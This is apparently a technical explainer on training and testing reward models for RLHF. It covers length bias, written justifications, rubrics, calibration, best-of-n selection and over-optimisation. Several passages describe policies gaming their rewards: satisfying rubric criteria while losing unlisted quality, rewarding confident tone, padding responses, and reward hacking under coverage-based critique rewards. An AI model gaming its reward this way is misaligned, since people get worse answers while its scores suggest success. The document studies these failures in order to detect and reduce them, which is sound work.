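| | RLHF | Nash learning | Least possible with one comparison per user |
|---|---|---|---|
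| No limit on how far the policy moves | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| KL limit on how far it moves | At least exponential in η | About η/2 | About η/2 |

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the team samples the two responses in a pair together instead of independently. This is probably partly because the sizes of the score gaps matter under a KL limit.

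Every method does worse as η rises, which seems backwards, since a higher η means more reliable labellers. But reliable labellers choose the better response almost every time whether it is slightly better or far better, so their clicks contain less information about how much they care. Gölz and colleagues give an exact lower bound for any method when each user makes one comparison:

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

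At η = 1, the worst-case ratio of the achievable value to the value the best method obtains is 1.08, so little value has to be lost. At η = 5, people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The ratio is then 2.53, and even the best method can end up with 40% of the achievable value.

These guarantees cover the worst-case population, so they don't mean that Nash learning does better in a typical case. In the A, B, C example, suppose again that each labeller values her favourite at 1 and her last choice at 0. If A's supporters value B at 0.5, the standard objective chooses the best response, B, and the Nash choice, A, achieves 76% of B's value. If they value B at 0, A is the best response and B achieves 82% of A's value. Labellers would click the same way in both cases, so to tell which case it is in, the team has to ask them how strongly they prefer one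 response to another, or have them rate each response.

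## Telling the model why a response was preferred

Suppose the labeller in the wine stain example picks response A. She may like it because it is short, because it sounds confident, or because she knows the steps work. The dataset records the same click in each case. Training then rewards whatever features predict the clicks, and the standard objective cannot favour the one that led her to choose A.

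Features that occur together are hard to separate. Imagine a dataset in which the more accurate response in every pair is also the longer one, and labellers choose it 80% of the time. The score gap that matches this rate is 1.39, and the network can reach it by rewarding accuracy, length or any mixture of the two. Suppose each feature shifts the hidden state in its own direction, and length shifts it twice as far. A head trained from zero then gets 1.11 of the gap from length and only 0.28 from accuracy. Given an accurate response and a longer, inaccurate one, it predicts that labellers will choose the accurate one just 30% of the time. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this, because the more accurate response is also the longer one in those pairs.

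### Length and other misleading cues

In 2024, Singhal and colleagues tried a reward based only on length. According to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation training alone.

Newer models still have this problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and the scores of a standard Bradley-Terry model, and attributes it to the objective because the training data had no explicit preference for length. Some of that correlation may reflect real quality, so *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) provides stronger evidence. On a benchmark of difficult requests, ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average response length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.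 A method that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens with at least comparable gains in quality, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested preference models for length bias while holding correctness fixed. Each school maths question had a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of that answer of about 480 words, and a wrong answer of about 180 words. A model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded, while several newer models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected.

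Other cues misled the same five models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise got right, the model favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Scores also varied slightly with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

### Repairs that keep the label binary

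The most direct fix is to balance the data. If the accurate response is shorter in half the pairs, length no longer predicts the label, so the reward model doesn't learn to favour it. Fein and colleagues' results show how easily a team can overcorrect.

Other repairs adjust the scores. *CoLD* (2025) lists several. One applies a penalty proportional to length. Another uses separate rewards for length and quality and recombines them to suit each query. A third uses a local regression to estimate the usual score at each length and subtracts it, which also removes some of the credit for quality if longer responses really are better on average.

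Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied the regression to five preference models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter responses, and three had a stronger correlation than before. The within-prompt result matters more for best-of-n, which chooses between responses to one prompt.

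Fein and colleagues instead edited the hidden states. They found a direction associated with length by subtracting the average hidden state of the short correct answers from that of the padded ones. They then removed the component along that direction before the head computed the score. With a direction fitted to general requests, the average within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 when choosing among 64 responses. With the maths-based version, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method couldn't fix agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

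Removing one cue can also make a policy rely on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The largest penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on a multiple-choice test unchanged. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and so pushed the policy towards the confident tone that preference models already reward. But confidence rose only slightly compared with the fall in accuracy, and shorter responses may leave less room to work out an answer. None of the 30 published fixes that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed was reported with enough information to rule out this kind of trade-off.

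All these methods need someone to name the misleading cue in advance. Collecting reasons is an attempt to record the right feature instead.

### Written justifications

In 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference to train a model that reads two responses, writes a justification and then names the better response. They also trained versions with less text to imitate, and tested them all on RewardBench.

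| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The concluding statement only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The reasons made the model worse overall, mostly on mathematics and code, though they helped on Chat-Hard, which is closest to the conversations in the training data. The researchers suspect that the model learns the reasons behind a choice better by itself than from people's explanations. The training method may also have hurt, because imitation rewards the model for predicting every word of a justification, and most of those words don't affect the verdict. The researchers had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations, and they caution that a larger or more structured dataset could give a different result.

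Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade a model's reasons against human ones in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They work with *generative reward models*, language models that write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning and reward them for choosing correctly. But a model that guesses will be right half the time, and it then gets the full reward even if its critique is bad. When existing models chose correctly, their critiques were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter model. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match a labeller's, so some of these critiques may have made other valid points.

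Their method compares the core points in the two critiques using F1, a score that falls when the model misses the labeller's points and when it adds others. The reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the choice is wrong
- 1 if the choice is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the choice is right and F1 is above 0.5,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose a labeller made two core points. A critique with three points that include both has an F1 of 0.8 and earns the bonus. A critique with ten points that include both has an F1 of 0.33 and doesn't. Measuring only how many of the labeller's points the critique covers would treat them alike, and the researchers found that this version tended to encourage reward hacking.

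Most of their 164,000 training pairs had no human critique. Giving the bonus only where critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus, so they trained another network to predict the reward from the model's critique and kept updating it as the critiques changed.

The bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference was larger after the researchers trained policies on the two models' judgements. Four language-model judges preferred the policy trained with the bonus in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%, and its responses were shorter. However, these judges may favour the kind of critique that language models can easily match.

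This result doesn't overturn the one from 2024, because both of the 2026 models wrote critiques. The experiment shows that better critiques help a model that writes them, but it didn't compare such a model with one that only chooses. Three scalar preference models with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.7% to 68.7% on the same test sets, all above the new 7-billion-parameter model, although their training data differed. Writing a critique also takes far more computation than producing one score.

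### Marked spans

A labeller can explain a choice more precisely by pointing to the text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people read pairs of long answers about a source document. As well as choosing the better answer, they highlighted the parts they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

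The model that wrote the answer then revised it one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each revision and the version before it formed a training pair, with the revision as the chosen response. These pairs address the problem of misleading cues because the two versions share most of their text and should differ mainly in what the labeller criticised.

Labellers took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they marked spans as well as choosing an answer, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose. Each pair of answers with marked spans yielded 10.4 training pairs on average, compared with one from a choice alone. The proportional increase in time was small partly because labellers already needed seven minutes to read and compare the answers. Marking spans would probably add a larger share to the time for short responses.

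CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly on the pairs, without a preference model. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers. The table gives Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

| Training pairs | Number | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 1383 |
| Two original answers, ranked by a labeller | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and its first revision | 277 | 1525 |
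| Original and its final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive revisions, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the best model and the one trained on ordinary choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points, but an automatic judge also found a large difference. The content of the pairs mattered much more than their number. Using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points.

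It is less clear how much of the gain came from the human feedback. The experiment did not include a model trained on revisions made without highlights, and a language model asked to improve its own answer might have produced some of the same benefit. Nobody labelled the extra pairs; CH-Wang and colleagues assume that each revision is better than the last, but acknowledge that an intermediate version could be worse because its style no longer matches. The labellers agreed moderately on which answer was better and hardly at all on which spans to mark, though people who mark different faults may still accept each other's points.

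Training a preference model on these pairs has two known difficulties. Edited pairs may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and near-identical versions may produce only small updates under the standard loss.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging a response, usually with a weight for each. Writing the criteria before anyone sees the responses makes explicit what the reward is supposed to measure. Developers used rubrics for evaluation before they used them for training. For example, HealthBench introduced rubrics for medical conversations in 2025.

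Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, generate a rubric for each prompt. A small model classifies the task, and GPT-5 then writes weighted criteria that overlap as little as possible and that a judge can assess one at a time. Another model turns requirements such as a word limit into short programs. For each response, a language model marks every criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the rubric score is the weighted average. The model also gives the whole response a mark out of ten. The reward for a prompt with checkable requirements is

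(rubric score + share of programs passed + α × overall mark/10) / (2 + α),

where α sets the influence of the overall mark.

Suppose the rubric for the wine stain question has three criteria: the method works on cotton (weight 3), the steps are in a safe order (weight 2), and the response warns against hot water (weight 1). A response that meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third gets a rubric score of (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. If it also keeps to the requested length and gets 8 out of 10 overall, then with α = 1 its reward is 0.82.

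On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall mark alone scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, so they seem to catch different faults. Adding the programs raised the score to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of a trained Skywork preference model. Replacing GPT-5 with an open model as the rubric writer lowered the full system's score by only 0.6 points.

The researchers also trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy separately on each kind of reward. Its average over two instruction-following tests and a writing test rose from 40.3 to 44.2 with the Skywork model, 47.2 with the rubric alone and 49.9 with the full reward. Most of the full reward's advantage over Skywork came from following instructions, which the programs check directly. On writing, the full reward scored 59.3 and Skywork 58.7.

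No labeller contributed to this reward, so the criteria are a language model's account of what people want. A team could have people write or correct the criteria, but whoever writes the rubric, it may leave out something important, or the judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two failures. In one experiment on medical questions, the researchers trained a policy using a strong judge, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare it with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The policy had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric omitted, such as precision, relevance and conciseness, and a better judge can't prevent this.

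Several recent methods try to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. It tracks hacking by having a stronger judge from a different model family check how many criteria the training judge wrongly accepted. Random removal can make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add missing criteria. Two other methods target these omissions directly. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise the criteria and their weights, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

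### Scoring partial responses

Another approach gets more detail from ordinary choices without asking people for reasons. A standard preference model can output a number at every token, but training uses only the last one, and the earlier ones are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them to predict the final score. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the score of the complete response, the loss for each pair adds two terms per response to the standard objective:

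a Σ (r_k − r_K)² + b Σ (r_k−1 − r_k)²,

where a and b are weights. The first term pulls every partial score towards the final one, and the second discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens. In both, training changes only the earlier score, so the noisy early values can't distort the later ones. Ideally, a partial score then equals the average final score over the ways the response might continue.

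With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy after reading only half of each response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed about the same. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at the halfway point rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the remaining numbers, which were correct.

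PPO normally trains a second network to predict the final score of an unfinished response. Partial scores allow one network to do both the scoring and the prediction, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, with no loss of quality. The scores also help to locate errors in mathematical reasoning, but much less well than the best models trained on labelled steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labelled steps.

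A drop in the score shows where the model's prediction changed, which can help a developer find out what the model is rewarding. It doesn't show why people preferred the other response. The partial scores are trained on the model's own final score, so if that score is higher for confident phrasing, they will rise at each confident phrase.

### Can people state their reasons?

People may not know why they chose a response, in which case their explanations are rationalisations. Some of Wu's participants who didn't report the swap rationalised, defending responses they had rejected. Others wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, so their explanations evidently still reflected some of what they had first preferred.

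Asking labellers for reasons may also change their choices, by encouraging the on-the-spot preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. A labeller who knows she must justify her answer could pick the response that is easier to defend, such as a well-organised one over a warmer one. A team can check for this by asking a random half of its labellers for reasons and comparing the two groups' choices.

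A reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the labeller's choice. "Response B gets the date wrong" is worth recording however the labeller came to notice it, because someone else can check it. "Response B feels cold" is harder to verify, but a team can revise B to sound warmer, change nothing else, and ask other people which version they prefer. If they have no preference, coldness probably wasn't the problem. CH-Wang and colleagues' method already produces such revisions, so testing a sample would require only extra labels.

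Rubrics have more trouble with qualities that people recognise but can't put into words. The medical experiment shows how much a written list can miss, and Weng and colleagues' results suggest that an overall judgement recovers some of it, although language models did the judging in both. Human labellers give an overall judgement when they choose the response they prefer. That is a good argument for still collecting their choices alongside their reasons, and for a reward like Wang, Wang and colleagues', which gives no credit for a matching explanation if the choice is wrong.

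## Testing the model and choosing between designs

Some tests of a preference model take minutes, while others need a full reinforcement learning run. It makes sense to run the quickest first, starting with held-out accuracy, then accuracy by category on a benchmark, calibration, best-of-n selection, and finally the quality of a policy trained on the scores. A preference model can pass the early tests and still produce a poor policy.

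### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

Wrong test labels limit the accuracy that any model can reach. Suppose 20% of the held-out labels are wrong at random. A perfect preference model always scores the better response higher, so it disagrees with every wrong label, and its measured accuracy is 80%. If a model orders a share t of pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is

0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.6t.

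If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly scores 74% on average, and one that orders 95% correctly scores 77%. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a team could easily miss the difference.

Agreement between labellers is lower than the ceiling that label errors put on a model's measured accuracy. If two labellers each make independent mistakes on 20% of pairs, the ceiling is 80%, but they agree on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers suggests that about 16% of their labels were wrong. If so, the ceiling was about 84%, and their model, with a measured accuracy of 72.4%, ordered about 83% of pairs correctly.

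Collecting several labels for each test pair and taking the majority raises the accuracy that a perfect reward model would score on the test set. If 20% of individual labels are wrong, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Test sets are small, so the extra labels are usually affordable.

These calculations assume random mistakes. If the wrong 20% of labels all came from labellers choosing the longer response, a model that learned the same bias could score 100%, while a perfect model would still score 80%. High held-out accuracy therefore can't show that the interface is sound. Comparing held-out accuracy with a ceiling estimated from repeated labels shows whether better training could help much. Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps.

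### Accuracy by category

An outside benchmark is useful because its labels didn't come through the team's own interface. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six categories, the preference model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. A model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would rank it first only 73% of the time.

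Those five categories are factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, and focus, which tests whether a response is on topic. When the benchmark came out, the leading model scored 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instructions. The overall score weights the categories equally, but precise instructions has only 160 prompts, so the 66.3% has a standard error of nearly four points.

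The sixth category, ties, tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model might give "red" a score of 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the model loses credit because the gap between "red" and "green" (2) is wider than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.5).

A preference model that does well on held-out labels but poorly on factuality may have learned from labellers who didn't check facts, or its base model may lack the knowledge. Training a different base model on the same labels helps to separate these explanations. Malik and colleagues found that the base model mattered far more than the preference data for mathematics, where models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat others ten times the size.

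Researchers can also use a benchmark to test common training practices. Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best models with two passes through the data, although the usual advice is one. They had picked these models as the best of many runs, so a second pass can evidently be harmless, but it may not help in general.

### Calibration

A preference model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often labellers make each choice. When it gives responses an 80% chance of winning, labellers should choose those responses about 80% of the time. This check needs only one label per pair because it averages over many pairs.

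The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, finds the difference between the average predicted probability and the actual accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Suppose the model predicts 70% on average for 600 pairs and is right on 65% of them, and predicts 90% on average for another 400 and is right on 75%. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15, or 9 percentage points.

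If the probabilities are too extreme by the same factor everywhere, the team can divide every score by a constant. This keeps the order of the responses, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty strength β by that constant.

Uneven errors are harder to fix. In the wine stain example, the fitted model was underconfident about two pairs and overconfident about the third, so no single constant corrects all three. Errors in both directions that persist with plenty of data suggest that preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, because Pukdee and colleagues proved that a flexible network would recover the true probabilities if they did. Calibration is less useful for finding interface problems, because a model can predict perfectly how often labellers will click the longer response even when the interface biases them towards it.

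Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the ties category and two models trained with a different method, whose scores they couldn't convert to probabilities in the same way. For each prompt, they used the Plackett-Luce formula to convert the four responses' scores to probabilities of being the best response. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without its exponentials, presumably by mistake, since negative scores could then give negative probabilities.) They pooled the predictions for all four responses and sorted them into ten bins.

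Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for focus and safety, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in focus and safety, while a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

Some of this correlation is automatic. If a model always gives one response nearly all the probability, its calibration error under this method is half its error rate, or 8 points at 84% accuracy and 15 points at 70%. The benchmark also treats one response as definitely correct. A preference model that accurately predicts an 80 to 20 split among labellers would look underconfident if the favoured response were always the correct one. The study therefore measures how well confidence tracks correctness on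 RewardBench 2, and a team still has to test calibration on its own labellers' choices. Thies and colleagues didn't test whether better calibration leads to better policies.

A change that improves accuracy can worsen calibration. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that this tended to happen when Bradley-Terry models learned from hard labels, which record only the winner. Soft labels, which reflect disagreement among labellers, produced smaller score gaps.

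### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling tests the preference model on the kind of responses it will have to score. The team samples n responses to each prompt from its own policy, takes the one the preference model scores highest, and has an independent panel compare it with a randomly chosen one. If the selected responses are much longer or more heavily formatted but the panel doesn't prefer them, the preference model has learned a misleading cue, possibly from the labelling interface.

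Malik and colleagues ran an automatic version with 113 preference models. Each model chose from 16 responses to each prompt, and the prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual questions and general requests. The models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark is better at ruling out weak models than at choosing between two good ones.

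Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can't reveal problems with their spacing, which matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose two preference models both rank A above B above C, and the starting policy gives each response a third of the time. The table shows the best policy for each model under a KL penalty with β = 0.5.

| Scores for A, B and C | Best-of-n picks | Policy gives A | Policy gives B | Policy gives C |
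|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | A | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | A | 77% | 13% | 10% |

If B contains a serious error that only careful readers notice, training with the first model would produce a much worse policy than training with the second, although both models have the same accuracy.

### Why higher accuracy may not give a better policy

Score gaps also affect how fast the policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a preference model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two independently sampled responses. If the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, the policy learns slowly, even if the scores rank them correctly.

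They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Making every gap ten times smaller cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate preference model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one. The same preference model can produce high variance with one policy and low variance with another, so no benchmark score can determine which model is best for every policy.

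The proof of the second result uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. Training on a learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward when the learned reward had higher variance. High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, because random scores can also have high variance. A team should also put the scores on a common scale before comparing models, since doubling every score quadruples the variance.

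Malik and colleagues tested 17 preference models by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Weak preference models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good ones. Policies were much worse when the preference model came from a different model lineage than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. As a result, some of the benchmark's top scorers produced poor policies. Malik and colleagues advise teams to train their own base model with a high-scoring model's recipe instead of downloading the finished model.

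Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with 13 preference models each and repeated every run three times, using another preference model, ArmoRM, to supply the true rewards. The rank correlation between a preference model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Each correlation is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.29, because it is based on only 13 preference models, but the results give little support for choosing a preference model by accuracy alone.

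Their theory gives one reason for the weak link. Suppose the policy often writes a mediocre response worth 0.8 and rarely writes an excellent one worth 1. Correct scores first make the mediocre response more likely, and training can then stall for a long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low score would move the policy towards the excellent one sooner. Other errors, such as misjudging a response the policy almost never writes, do no harm.

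Shang and colleagues therefore propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which ignores a misranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make that response more common. This metric usually predicted policy improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch with language models that judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the reasoning judges had lower best ratings than those trained with the immediate judges. In a separate test of one reasoning judge at different stages of its training, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better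 policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The policies were rated by a learned "gold" judge that also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A different language model compared 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the one from the policy trained with an immediate-answer judge in 42 of them, which is inconclusive.

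The final test should therefore measure the policy itself. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate against a chosen opponent, or the average of an increasing function of the preference probability, is the only measure consistent with both which responses people prefer and how often the policy writes them. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't account for how often the policy writes each response, and it may rarely write anything like the responses in the set.

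### Measuring over-optimisation

To find out when over-optimisation starts, a team saves the policy at regular intervals during training and records each version's average score from the preference model used in training. The team also measures each version's quality independently, ideally by its win rate against the starting policy as judged by people who have time and good tools. Over-optimisation starts where the two measures diverge. Plotting both against KL divergence as well as training steps makes it easier to compare runs in which the policy changes at different speeds.

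Human judgements are expensive, and detecting a small decline takes many of them. Detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,000 comparisons per version, and even then the fall is only about 2.3 standard errors. Teams therefore often use a larger preference model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues did. The judge should be trained on different labels and built on a different base model from the model being tested, or the two may make the same mistakes.

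Raychev and colleagues rated their policies every ten steps, usually for about 460 steps. By the end, ratings had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 Elo points with the immediate-answer judges and 130 with the reasoning judges. In one run, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 but ended at 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge, a decline that a team looking only at peak ratings would have missed.

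However, the fall from a peak overstates the decline, because the highest of many noisy ratings is usually too high. If true quality stayed flat over 47 ratings, each with an independent error of 30 Elo points, the peak would still be about 65 points above the final rating on average. Raychev and colleagues also report the average of each run's five best ratings, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. It is safer to choose a version using one set of comparisons and measure its quality with another.

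Reading some of the responses is also worthwhile. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy began with the same line. Win rates can miss such repetition because each comparison shows only one story from each policy.

### From symptom to change

The table lists common test results with a likely cause for each. Several causes can produce the same result, so designers should confirm the cause before making a change.

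| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy and retest agreement are both low | Labellers are guessing, or the question is unclear | Repeat pairs unchanged, swapped and reworded | Clarify the question, add tools, or collect several labels per pair |
| Held-out accuracy is low but retest agreement is high | Labellers have different tastes, or the model needs more data | Compare labellers' choices on shared pairs; train on half the data | Model groups separately, or add comparisons |
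| Held-out accuracy is high but factuality is low | Labellers don't check facts | Add pairs with known answers | Add search and a separate factual check |
| Best-of-n picks long responses that the panel doesn't prefer | Labels reward length, or length goes with quality in the data | Show labellers padded and original versions | Balance lengths in the data; revise the screen if labellers favour padding |
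| Probabilities are too extreme everywhere | Overfitting to single labels | Fit one scaling constant on held-out pairs | Rescale the scores, train for less time, or try label smoothing |
| Probabilities are wrong in both directions | Preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula | Collect many labels on pairs that form loops | Try group scores or a model that scores pairs directly |
| Accuracy is low on near-identical responses | Small updates, or labels that are guesses | Measure retest agreement on those pairs | If agreement is high, try NormBT; otherwise improve the labels |
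| Best-of-n works but the policy improves slowly | Low reward variance | Measure score spread on the policy's own responses | Normalise scores within each prompt, or collect pairs with clearer differences |
| A high-scoring public model trains a poor policy | It comes from a different model lineage, or learned from different prompts | Train the same recipe on the policy's base model and prompts | Use the retrained model |
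| The score rises while the win rate falls | Over-optimisation | Have people compare saved versions of the policy | Stop earlier, strengthen the KL penalty, or label new responses |

Suppose a team is building an assistant for household advice. Its preference model matches 76% of held-out labels, and labellers make the same choice 74% of the time when they see a pair again. If their mistakes are random and equally likely on every pair, about 15% of the labels are wrong. Even a perfect model would then match only about 85% of the labels, and this model orders about 88% of pairs correctly. The team has no reason yet to suspect a problem with the loss.

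On RewardBench 2, however, the model scores 93% on focus and only 58% on factuality. In the best-of-16 test, the original labellers prefer the selected responses to random ones 64% of the time, but an independent panel with a search engine prefers them only 51% of the time. The selected responses also average 310 words, compared with 190 for the random ones. Based on the table, the cause may be that labellers aren't checking facts or that the labels reward length.

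The team tests both explanations with 200 comparisons each. When labellers see a correct and an incorrect response of equal length, they choose the correct one 62% of the time. When they see an original response and a padded copy, they choose the padded one 53% of the time, which could be an even split plus chance variation. Unchecked facts are therefore the better explanation, although length could still predict the labels for other reasons. Label smoothing or NormBT wouldn't help much, because neither can supply facts the labellers missed.

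The team then randomly assigns labellers to the old screen or one with a search panel and a separate factual check. Labellers using the new screen choose the correct response 81% of the time but take three times as long per pair, so the team trains a new preference model on a third as many labels to keep the cost equal. Held-out accuracy on the new labels is 73%, lower than before, but factuality rises to 71%, and the independent panel now prefers the best-of-16 responses 60% of the time. The team keeps the new screen and the standard objective. It then trains a policy for a short run and has the independent panel compare saved versions, because a better best-of-16 result doesn't guarantee a better policy.
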